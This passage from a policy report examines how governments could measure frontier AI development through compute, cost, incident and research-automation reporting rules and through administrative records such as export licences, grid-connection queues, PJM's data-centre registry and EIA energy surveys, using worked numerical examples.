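A federal law could still disrupt the state data. California can accept compliance with certain federal incident rules in place of its own, and New York's new office can do the same, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If developers began reporting to the federal government instead, the states' incident counts would fall even if just as many incidents occurred.

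### Which fields would make a time series

Someone who wanted to build a trend from these regimes would find the following:

| Quantity | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a model | Above 10^26; more if BIS asked | A figure, on request | Above 10^26 |
| Computing power of clusters | A figure and a location | Not required | Not required |
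| Energy used in training | Not required | A figure or estimate, on request | Not required |
| Cost of training | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Capability | Red-team results | The developer's evaluations | The developer's own summary |
| Incidents | Not required | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |

No government requires frontier developers to report the cost of training. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could easily have asked for it, since its ordinary industry surveys under the Defense Production Act usually include questions on investment, research spending and financial performance.

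A usable record of compute would list the total number of operations and what that total includes, the dates of the training run, and the number and type of chips. The cost record would list the total amount spent, with separate figures for chips, staff and failed experiments. The capability record would list scores on a shared test, such as AISI's fixed task sets, rather than on tests that each developer designs.

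Incident reports and risk summaries can't substitute for these fields. An official might learn from a quarterly summary that a developer now considers its internal models more dangerous, which is useful, but she can't plot it on a chart. Officials can count incidents, but they also need a measure of use to interpret the count. Suppose developers report ten incidents in one year and 20 in the next, while the hours that AI agents work rise from one million to four million. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen from ten to five per million hours. Officials couldn't calculate this rate from the three items that Davis Wright Tremaine lists for a Californian incident report.

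### A fixed threshold and a changing group

Even if the reports recorded compute perfectly, their average would be misleading if the group of developers reporting kept changing. When BIS proposed its rule in 2024, the threshold of 10^26 operations was above nearly every model in use. If a developer's largest training run used an eighth of that amount and its compute doubled every six months, it would reach the threshold in 18 months. Companies well behind the few most advanced developers would then start to report too.

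Suppose two developers report runs of 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations, an average of 3 × 10^26. Four smaller developers are at 3 × 10^25 each and don't have to report. Over the next year all six quadruple their compute. The two leaders reach 8 × 10^26 and 16 × 10^26, and the other four cross the reporting threshold with 1.2 × 10^26 each. The official average rises by only 60 per cent, to 4.8 × 10^26, because it now includes the four smaller developers.

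An analyst can avoid this by following the same companies over time, or by tracking only the largest run. Raising the threshold keeps the group small but removes the companies that fall below it from the data. BIS expected to update its thresholds regularly. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, but Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so, and cites researchers who recommend 10^26 with periodic reviews. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft of the California law would have let the attorney general change the definitions. Under the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

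Another option is to apply reporting rules to companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed this because a rule based on a model's compute may quickly become outdated, and noted that America already regulates banks and insurers as companies. This approach would also produce more useful data. A company that remains covered would report its small training runs as well as its large ones, so the data would show whether developers began to get better models from less compute.

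### Compute figures that nobody checks

None of these regimes independently checks reported compute, so developers have some room to decide what counts. Biden's order applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while BIS's proposed rule applied to a training run of that size. If a developer had used 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 would have been reportable under the order. Under the proposed rule, the developer might have argued that these were two separate runs, each below the threshold. Ansari adds that a developer could spread training across reporting boundaries, or use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

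Officials could catch some errors with simple arithmetic if they had both cluster and model data. A cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second can perform at most 5.2 × 10^26 operations in 60 days. If its owner reported a 60-day run of 9 × 10^25 operations on the whole cluster, the chips would have averaged only 17 per cent of their rated speed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as long breakdowns, but an official would have reason to ask for the logs. Under Biden's order, BIS could have made this comparison, and the Defense Production Act would have let it inspect the records. Officials get no cluster figure under the state laws, so they cannot make the comparison.

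Cloud companies could provide a second source, because their billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as possible today. It would miss any developer that trains in its own data centres, and it would undercount the chips used by a developer that rents from several providers unless somebody combined the providers' records.

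## Proposals to report compute use and automated research

Existing reporting laws are mainly meant to reveal dangers. A form for tracking trends would ask the same companies for the same quantities at regular intervals, even if nothing alarming had happened. It would also define what each quantity includes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called for such definitions because compute has no generally accepted accounting standard. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguous counting rules could create loopholes in laws that use thresholds. They also want standards that don't discourage developers from reducing risks. If compute for safety tests counted towards a threshold, for example, a developer just below it would have a reason to test less.

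### A pilot for Britain

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a plan for a small voluntary scheme that asked developers to give the government private figures. Two years earlier, Whittlestone and Clark had mostly wanted governments to measure what an ordinary customer could see. Since then, OpenAI had withheld the training compute of GPT-4.

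Under one proposal, developers would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a British government unit, for models that used a lot of compute or had especially general abilities. Each report would give the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how they were networked, where they were and who provided them. It would also list every evaluation and its result. Developers would ideally send the first version at least a month before training began, and fuller versions during training, a month before release and after release. Officials could then compare planned compute with actual compute, which they can't do with outside estimates.

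Mulani and Whittlestone thought one policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot. Developers already had the compute figures because they have to budget for training runs. The plan's larger risks were that secrets would leak to competitors and that developers would run fewer evaluations if the results could be used against them. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed strict limits on who could read the full reports, and assurances about how the government would use them, perhaps including protection from liability.

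Britain pursued access to models instead. In the week the proposal appeared, the government secured pledges of early access from three leading developers, and AISI now tests some models before release. But AISI does not regularly publish figures on training compute, and in December 2025 it still relied partly on Epoch AI's estimates. This suggests that developers never routinely reported their compute, though they may have shared some numbers in confidence. Mulani and Whittlestone had warned that access to a model could not replace the reports, because using a model does not reveal all the information the reports would contain.

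### Accounts for every chip-hour

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want accounts of everything a company's chips do. Both worked on *AI 2027*, and their aim is to verify a slowdown in which companies move compute from research to serving customers. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, included a temporary pause on improving frontier models. To enforce it, a government could require companies to spend all their compute on inference, which means running models that they have already trained. Dean and Larsen's accounts would let some research continue, so somebody has to measure how much. The process has four steps:

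1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The log also records who started the job, the type of chip and the time, and often the model and data.
2. The company converts all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. It uses AI and human reviewers to sort the workloads into capabilities work and other work, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
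3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios and an estimated error rate.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The ratio used to convert hours on different chips into a common unit can change the share of compute attributed to research. Suppose a company uses 10,000 hours on H100s to serve customers and 10,000 hours on newer chips for research. If one newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 67 per cent of the company's compute. If it counts as three, research takes 75 per cent. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that the usual hardware measures show theoretical limits instead of actual performance, and that they become less comparable as chip designs diverge. Statisticians would therefore need the original hours for each type of chip to recalculate old figures when the ratios change.

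Sorting the workloads is harder. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it helps make AI more capable in any way, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports such work. Customers' conversations also count if the company later trains on them. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute that falls outside the category. That may be good enough for enforcing a slowdown. For a time series, the boundary also has to stay fixed, because moving it would look like a change in research.

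### From 66 to 20 per cent

In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, a company that isn't slowing down spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research. Another 2 per cent serves customers whose conversations feed into training, which brings the capabilities share to 66 per cent. Of the rest, 19 per cent serves other customers, 4 per cent runs classifiers that check for misuse, 4 per cent goes to other research and 7 per cent is idle. If the company slows down, the capabilities share falls to 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

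These percentages don't show how much research the company does. For that, an official also needs the total:

capabilities compute = total compute × capabilities share

If the company's total stays at 100 units, its capabilities compute falls from 66 units to 20, but if the total grows to 330 units, 20 per cent is 66 units again and the company does as much research as before. A company whose total compute doubled every year would get back to 66 units in about 21 months. A form for tracking trends should therefore include totals as well as shares, even if only the government sees the totals.

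Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They claim additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This estimate is based on argument rather than a trial audit, and it assumes auditors could deal with the kinds of cheating that worry Dean and Larsen most, such as doing research on outside compute or labelling capabilities research as something else.

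If the error is six percentage points of total compute, a reported share of 20 per cent could be anywhere from 14 to 26 per cent. An official could easily distinguish that from 66 per cent, but couldn't tell whether a rise from 20 to 23 per cent was real.

As one safeguard, the basic method would require the company to publicly describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it has labelled as non-capabilities work, chosen in proportion to their compute. If the company had mislabelled 10 per cent of the compute in that category, the chance that the sample would include at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. Somebody would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from the company's own description.

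### AI's part in AI research

According to Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant early sign of rapid capability gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that officials rethink their longer-term scenarios if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research. Officials can apply that test only if everyone agrees on what the percentage measures.

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) says the proposal aims to give federal officials a better view of a cycle that may be accelerating. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the proposal came while Clayton's task force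 was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

Two months earlier, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had described a system in which developers would file confidential quarterly reports, with auditable measures of how far they had automated their research and information on how humans oversee it. They would report any material change within four business days, and the government would publish combined results once a year.

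The duty would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This would include a start-up with a big training budget but few sales, which California doesn't count as a large developer. Companies would have to calculate their training costs to find out whether they were covered, but the test alone would show only that a company had spent at least $100 million.

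The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants more detail and wants most of it in public. Its August report, by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, asks companies to publish, among other things:

- how their numbers of human research staff and their use of AI in research change over time
- how much compute runs experiments designed by AI, compared with experiments designed by people
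- how often people review or correct AI's work, for each type of task
- how compute divides between the stages of training, other research and paying customers
- how far internal models are ahead of released ones

IFP doesn't want the law to require these figures. It wants Congress to require disclosure about risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave. It also supports the reporting rules in the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill that would require developers to report an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could materially speed up AI research. Such a report could be an important warning, but it would cover only a single event.

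IFP hopes employees and industry bodies can persuade companies to publish voluntarily, as they once did. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Sarma and colleagues are less optimistic, because a company that publishes alone may help its competitors or invite regulation. I think ARI's compulsory filings are better for building a time series, because a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the numbers become embarrassing, but the filings would give the public only a yearly total.

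In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a later GovAI paper, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also advise governments to collect some measures in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. These include how companies distribute compute and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. A company that spent $800 million on chips and $200 million on researchers would have a capital share of 80 per cent. The share could rise because AI was replacing researchers or because chips had become more expensive, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together.

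### What companies report about themselves

Companies already publish some figures, but they measure different things, so nobody can use them to rank the companies or calculate an industry average. Chan and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates half of its new code. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. In one experiment, according to IFP, Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and reported a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

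Even within one company, the reported share of work done by AI can depend on the measure used. Suppose AI writes 90 per cent of a company's code and completes 400 of its 1,000 research tasks. Those 400 tasks are short and would have taken people 2,000 hours, out of 20,000 for all 1,000 tasks. The company could truthfully report that AI does 90, 40 or 10 per cent of the work. Only the first figure would exceed the 50 per cent threshold that Sarma and colleagues suggest.

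OpenAI also announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI both set the goal and decided when it had been met. It calls its measurements preliminary and says it published them with its methods partly to encourage other companies to disclose more. If those companies invent their own methods, however, the public still won't be able to see an industry trend from the additional figures.

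People also disagree about what AI's use in research means. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take it as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A standard indicator wouldn't settle this disagreement, but both sides could refer to the same measurement.

A measure of the automated share of research would have to specify what counts as automated work, what total to divide it by, which period it covers and who makes the judgement. One possible measure is the share of a quarter's research GPU-hours used by jobs that an AI agent started without a person's approval. Dean and Larsen's logs would provide much of the data, because they would link each research job to any agent that started it. If these jobs used 3 million of one company's 10 million GPU-hours and 1 million of another's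 2 million, the combined share would be 4 million out of 12 million, or 33 per cent. Averaging the two companies' percentages would wrongly give 40 per cent.

This indicator can mislead too, because one huge training run started by a person could outweigh thousands of small experiments that agents designed and ran. A government would therefore also want figures on staff numbers or researchers' time.

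### Costs, secrets and gaming

Some measures take more work to report than others. Chan and colleagues consider staff numbers, the distribution of compute and the capital share relatively easy to track. Measuring how researchers spend their time takes somewhat more work, and controlled trials that compare people with AI take much more. Dean and Larsen's accounts would take a lot of work to set up because the company has to label every job. A government could start by requesting a few quarterly totals that companies already need for their budgets.

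Trade secrets are a more serious problem. Competitors might infer from a sudden rise in a company's training compute that a new model is coming. IFP replies that most leading companies in America and China already know the general technical facts, and that the public interest in companies' automation of research outweighs commercial concerns. It makes an exception for some breakthroughs that foreign competitors don't know about. The first reply is convincing for general findings about how models improve with compute, but less convincing for a company's research plans. Publishing allocations every two weeks would reveal more about those plans than publishing them a year later.

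Companies could also improve their figures by reclassifying work. Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capabilities research makes this harder, because a company can't exclude a project just by pointing to its safety benefits. Dean and Larsen also want companies to state that they don't mislabel such research or move it to outside compute. These statements would first go into the safety frameworks that California requires, and later into financial disclosures or another channel that carries real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to avoid making false statements. They concede that executives could still lie or employees could hide work from them.

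Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that this could happen without anyone deliberately deceiving the auditors, as staff resolve each doubtful case in the company's favour. The pressure to do so would be strong if a law capped capabilities research at 20 per cent of compute, and weaker if the government used the figure only to follow a trend. Collecting several measures also makes skewed reports easier to detect. For example, officials would have good reason to question a company that reported less automation while its research staff shrank and its research compute grew.

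An auditor might be less demanding if the company can choose and pay a more lenient one. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares a market for AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. ARI's plan for checking safety frameworks addresses part of this problem. Companies would eventually choose one accredited examiner for each area of risk, but the government would assign a second and carry out some examinations itself. The same arrangement could work for accounts of compute use if the government employed people who could read the logs.

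## Government records that already show AI compute

A new reporting form needs a law or the companies' consent. Governments also hold administrative records, data that they collected in order to run a programme such as export licensing. Nobody designed these records to measure AI, but several of them show where chips are going and how much power they will have. The main ones in the United States are:

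| Record | What it shows | When it becomes available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Buyer, destination, type and number of chips | Before shipment | Domestic sales and exports that need no licence |
| Customs entries | Importer, country of origin, value, product code | Within days or weeks | Where the goods go next |
| Grid-connection requests | Site, power requested, planned start | Often years before a site opens | Whether anyone builds the site |
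| Utility filings | Large supply contracts, electricity sold | From months before opening to a year or more after | Power that a site generates itself |
| Building and air permits | Floor area, cooling, backup generators | Months or years before a site opens | The chips inside |
| Company accounts | Spending on equipment and buildings | One to two months after the period ends | Individual sites, and most private companies |
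| Public contracts | Price and description of what the state buys | Usually within days, later for defence | Private purchases |

An export licence records how many chips a seller may ship, which can be more than the seller does ship. If officials approve the export of 100,000 chips and the seller ships 60,000, only the shipping declarations show the difference. Customs entries record goods that arrive, but a server full of AI chips can have the same product code as an ordinary server. Officials can sometimes tell them apart by value, since few ordinary servers cost $300,000.

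Air permits can help estimate a data centre's power demand. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and the permit usually lists their number and size. For example, forty 3 MW generators can supply 120 MW. If the operator has bought a fifth more capacity than the site needs, the site's demand is about 100 MW.

Accounts and contracts are more informative about cost. A company that reports $10 billion of spending on property and equipment may have bought warehouses as well as data centres. A contract for a public supercomputer can show what the state paid for a known number of chips, though a large private buyer may get a different price.

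### From megawatts to chips

The records that arrive earliest mostly describe power and buildings, so an analyst has to convert megawatts into chips. Some of a site's electricity runs the cooling and other equipment. The overhead factor is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, which gives:

number of chips = site power / (overhead factor × power per installed chip)

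The power per installed chip includes the chip's share of the server's memory, ordinary processors and networking. A site with 100 MW and an overhead factor of 1.25 has 80 MW for computing. That can power 50,000 chips at 1.6 kW per installed chip, about 67,000 at 1.2 kW, or 40,000 at 2.0 kW.

A site can gain compute while using fewer chips. If the 1.2 kW chip performs 10^15 operations per second and a newer 2.0 kW chip performs 2.5 × 10^15, the site has a maximum speed of 6.7 × 10^19 operations per second with the older chips and 10^20 with the newer ones. That is 50 per cent more compute from 40 per cent fewer chips. An operator who swapped the old chips for the new ones would keep the same 100 MW connection, so the grid records would not change.

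Power records can't separate training from serving customers either. Fifty thousand chips of the kind in the earlier examples could exceed 10^26 FLOP in about two months of training, but they could use a similar amount of electricity if they only answered customers' questions. Detailed meter readings offer some hints, because customers' demand tends to fall at night while a training run continues, but a company can fill the quiet hours with research. IFP reports that leading AI companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers, but this doesn't show what any one site is doing. To find out, an official would need the company's own job logs, which Dean and Larsen want auditors to check.

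### The Texas queue

Companies have requested about 474 GW of large grid connections in Texas, more than five times the peak demand of about 85 GW that the state's grid reached in August 2023. At 500 chips per megawatt, as in the example above, 474 GW would power 237 million chips, about 12 times Epoch AI's estimate of the number in the world.

The total is so large mainly because applying costs little. A developer that wants one 1 GW site may add 3 GW to the queue by applying in three places, then build wherever it can get power first. Other developers apply before they have a customer or financing, because a place in the queue is itself valuable. The total also includes some applications for factories or other plants instead of data centres.

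Suppose every genuine project appears in the queue three times. Without the duplicates, 158 GW remains. If developers complete half of these projects, the total falls to 79 GW. If the completed sites use 60 per cent of the power they requested, it falls to 47 GW, a tenth of the queue. These fractions are invented, and the queue alone can't show the real ones.

An analyst could use the queue to measure growth if the share of duplicates stayed constant, but that share depends on the rules. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, makes large customers pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests that might lead them to withdraw. The fee is tiny compared with the cost of a 1 GW data centre, so the disclosure may matter more. If the disclosure rule removed half of the duplicates, the queue would shrink even if construction didn't slow. IFP also reports that Texas halted new grid approvals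 in 2026 pending an audit, which makes the figures before and after the halt hard to compare.

Officials could correct for this by tracking each request to its outcome. The US Department of Energy argued for similar tracking in October, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). The department wanted to be able to track continuously whether a project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled, so that the right customers pay for new power plants. After a few years, a statistician could use the same record to calculate what share of the requested megawatts companies build.

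### PJM's registry of large customers

PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in the Midwest and mid-Atlantic. In July 2026, its board proposed a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW (Aton 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The registry would record each customer's location, service area and whether it had its own power supply. The plan would also have let PJM cut power early in a shortage to large customers without their own generation.

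The plan needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets. In a June order to PJM, FERC (2026) noted concerns that the grid was not integrating large users efficiently. On 9 October it rejected most of PJM's plan. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission thought the power cuts would intrude on states' authority and might discriminate against some customers.

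FERC let PJM start the registry on 12 October. The registry could list each data centre's electricity suppliers, its opening date and how quickly its demand will rise, according to Kearney's *Une commission américaine approuve le registre des centres de données*. It could also cover backup generators, their fuel and their location. Utilities have to file the entries. These include factories as well as data centres, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

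The schedule of rising demand is especially useful because a site with a 300 MW connection may draw only 60 MW in its first year, and an analyst who converted the full 300 MW into chips would overestimate their number fivefold. But none of the reported fields covers the number or type of chips, or what they are used for.

The 50 MW threshold also leaves out many sites. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, covers 403 large American data centres, about three-quarters of which had a capacity of 50 MW or less. The registry would probably miss a smaller share, because several buildings on one campus may count as a single customer. Even so, a separate 45 MW site could hold 22,500 chips at 1.6 kW each without appearing in the registry.

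In November PJM proposed a further change that would combine requests from large customers and power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Planners could then compare new demand with new supply on the same timetable.

### Data centres on Form EIA-861

American utilities report each year on Form EIA-861 how much electricity they sold and to how many customers. The form goes to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. It divides customers into homes, businesses, industry and transport, so a data centre's use can't be separated from a much larger total, usually the one for businesses.

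Congress appears to have changed this with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The act makes EIA revise Form 861 to cover computing sites, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 that draws on the legal website JD Supra. IBTimes UK's *US Energy Bill Promises 'Cheaper, Cleaner Energy', Says Senator* reports that the Senate passed the act on 19 November 2026. The House followed on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, and President Trump signed it two days later, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*.

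This secondhand account fits the original bill. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes a section of the September version that would require new reporting on data centres' electricity demand. But Congress amended the bill before passing it. The September version gave FERC 270 days to revise a policy on transmission prices, while Coin Insider gives the final deadline as 90 days. The reporting section may have changed too, so its exact scope is less certain than the votes.

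If utilities do report data centres separately, dividing their annual sales to data centres by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power supplied. Sales of 876 GWh, for example, equal an average of 100 MW. But the September bill's definition of a data centre included cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, so the reported total could rise without any growth in AI, or stay flat while AI replaced mining.

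The figures will also arrive late. EIA usually publishes the annual results in October of the following year, so a data centre that opened in January 2028 would not affect the published figures until October 2029. Utilities can report only the electricity they sell, so a site that runs on its own gas turbines would be missing from the data. EIA has separately proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

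### What the state could add to public estimates

Outside groups already combine some of these records. Epoch AI uses permits and satellite images to track large data centres. Cooling equipment is often visible from above, and its capacity limits how much heat the computers inside can produce. An analyst can use that capacity to estimate the site's power, and then use the power to estimate the number of chips. Repeated images also show whether construction has started, which a permit cannot show.

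Guidi and colleagues used private listings of data centres and checked them against satellite images. They estimated that their 403 sites consumed 93.66 TWh of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, about 2 per cent of American consumption. They assumed that the sites ran at an average of 66.3 per cent of capacity. The total would be about 71 TWh at 50 per cent and 113 TWh at 80 per cent.

A government with access to utilities' meter readings could replace that assumption with a measurement. Records of chip sales could narrow the range further. Suppose they show that a company delivered 45,000 chips, each needing 1.8 kW, to the 100 MW site in the earlier example. With overhead, those chips need about 101 MW, which matches the connection, so the government would have a count of 45,000 chips instead of an estimate of 40,000 to 67,000.

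If the meter then shows an average of only 60 MW, many of the chips are probably idle or not yet running. If the company had delivered 90,000 chips, they would need more than 200 MW, so about half could not be running at the site. The owner may be storing them for its next building, or may have sent them abroad illegally. Satellite images would not show either, but comparing the sales and meter records would give an export official a reason to ask.

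### Why agencies keep the files apart

Different laws govern the files. BIS, which also licenses chip exports, generally has to keep licence applications confidential. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires federal agencies to share data with statistical agencies where practicable, unless another law forbids it. Information can therefore move into a statistical agency more easily than out of it. If the agency has promised to use companies' answers only for statistics, it can't tell BIS that a particular site seems to have 45,000 chips too many. The joined file would produce better totals, but export officials couldn't use it to investigate anyone.

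Many of the useful records are held outside the federal government. Local and state offices issue the building and air permits, utilities hold the meter readings, and PJM is a private organisation that FERC regulates. A federal office would need an agreement or a legal order for each source. Counties may also keep permits as scanned documents, which staff would have to read and code before matching them with other records.

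These records are hard to match because the same data centre often appears under several names. A developer may apply for the building permit through a company it created for one project. The landlord may hold the electricity account, a server manufacturer may import the chips, and a cloud company may record the spending. If an analyst correctly matches 90 per cent of sites at each of three steps, and the errors are unrelated, she links only 73 per cent across all the files. She is most likely to miss the sites with complicated ownership, which may be the ones an export official cares about most.

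The files also differ in what they count. PJM's registry starts at 50 MW for a single site, while EIA's proposed survey starts at 1 MW. The September version of the energy bill set a 20 MW threshold for its rules on who pays for new infrastructure, and several sites under common ownership could be combined to meet it. The number of data centres also depends on the definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, some analysts count only data centres that occupy whole buildings. The two types in that group held 74 per cent of servers in 2023.

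An analyst who is too quick to remove records as duplicates can undercount. FERC raised a related concern about PJM's plan to divide the cost of new power supplies between areas according to their growth in demand. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* reports that the commission feared PJM's measure of growth would miss large customers already included in PJM's baseline forecast.

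A government could avoid some of these problems by giving every large data centre a permanent ID number and requiring it on permits, grid requests and utility reports. That would cost far less than a new survey, though it would not help much with older records.

### Keeping track of chip sales

IFP wants BIS to build a registry of AI chips. Chipmakers would have to identify their customers, and BIS would collect this information to check that chips don't reach untrusted buyers. IFP says the registry would also help the government verify claims about AI development and gather intelligence.

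IFP is mainly concerned with China. It estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the United States has access to only about ten times as much. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, orders placed with chip factories through possible front companies, and cloud services. A government that looked only at production would therefore overstate the American lead by a factor of five to ten.

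Unlike the records in the table, a registry would count chips directly, including those sold within the United States. Officials could add up sales and subtract retired chips instead of converting megawatts into chip counts. They would still have to allow for delays between sale and use. If a company bought 20,000 chips a month and took three months to install them, about 60,000 of its chips would not yet be running.

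A record of sales also misses some chips. Google designs AI chips largely for its own data centres and doesn't sell the ones it keeps, so the registry would have to cover internal deliveries too. Buyers can resell chips, so BIS would also need records of later owners. IFP also assumes that tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would leave nearly all production with American chipmakers. An American registry can't give a world total as long as China produces some of its own chips.

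Chip use through cloud services is harder to track because the chips never change hands. The White House has claimed that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the Chinese model that AISI and CAISI tested together, on advanced Nvidia chips that it used through cloud services in Thailand. A registry could correctly list the owner and location of all those chips without mentioning Moonshot. IFP also supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to verify where AI chips are. That could expose a smuggled chip, but it wouldn't flag a rented one that was where its owner had said it was. To find out who was using the rented chip, officials would need the cloud company's customer records.

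## The energy statistics agency as a model for an AI statistics office

Grid operators, export officials and county planners each have some of the data on AI computing, but none of them is responsible for combining it and publishing a total. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), a statistical agency inside the Department of Energy, does this for oil, gas, coal and electricity. EIA has also spent several years trying to measure computing's electricity use, and its experience gives some idea of how quickly an AI statistics office could work.

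### An oil shortage without official figures

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States, and federal officials couldn't tell how bad the resulting shortage was. They took their main figures on oil stocks and gas reserves from two trade associations, the American Petroleum Institute and the American Gas Association, whose members gained from higher prices. Many voters and members of Congress suspected the companies of holding back supplies, and the government had no data of its own to verify the figures. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), which argues for requiring data centres to report, quotes a complaint that the government was "woefully ignorant of basic energy facts".

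Congress created the Federal Energy Administration in 1974 and told it to collect, analyse and publish information from companies that produce or consume energy. In 1976 Congress added an Office of Energy Information and Analysis to the agency, which also had to make forecasts and answer questions from congressional committees. The 1977 law that set up the Department of Energy turned this office into the Energy Information Administration (EIA).

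Philanthropists fund most of the work of today's outside groups, so the trade associations' data is more like the figures that AI companies publish about themselves, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many research tasks its agents complete. Companies also choose when to release these figures.

### What the law gives EIA

EIA can require companies to report data. The 1974 Act gives it this power over facilities engaged in "major energy consumption" as well as energy suppliers, as Senator Warren's office pointed out in a March 2026 letter. Most of the active forms in EIA's *Survey Forms* are mandatory. For example, about 500 oil and gas companies have to report their reserves every year, so the government no longer depends on a trade association for that number.

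The law prevents anyone else in the government from vetoing the measurements and forecasts that EIA publishes (EIA, 2026). CAISI, the American testing centre, has no such protection, and its staff reportedly had to stop publishing test results in June 2026. The same order to EIA would conflict with the law. However, a president can still choose EIA's head, and Congress can still cut its budget.

EIA also publishes forecasts. Its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* prints them in the same tables as historical data and distinguishes them only by formatting, so readers have to look closely to see which numbers are forecasts. The difference matters because energy forecasts can be badly wrong. According to ARI, American utilities in the 1970s assumed that two decades of steady growth in electricity use would continue. They overlooked slower economic growth, conservation and rising energy costs, spent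 billions of dollars on unneeded capacity, and charged their customers for it. If a utility plans for growth of 7 per cent a year and demand grows by only 3 per cent, it will have about 46 per cent too much capacity after ten years. Measured consumption would show the gap after a year or two, unless someone had used forecasts to fill in missing months.

In January 2026, EIA projected that American electricity demand would have its strongest four-year growth since 2000 and called data centres the main driver. It made this projection before starting the pilot surveys meant to measure how much electricity data centres use.

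### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

EIA's attempt to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024 was partly a trial run for surveying AI data centres, since miners also run buildings full of computers. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency normally has to publish its plan for a survey and take comments for 60 days before sending it out. It then submits the plan to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must allow at least 30 days for further comments and decide within 60. The agency can ask OMB for emergency approval if the delay is likely to harm the public, but that approval lasts at most 180 days.

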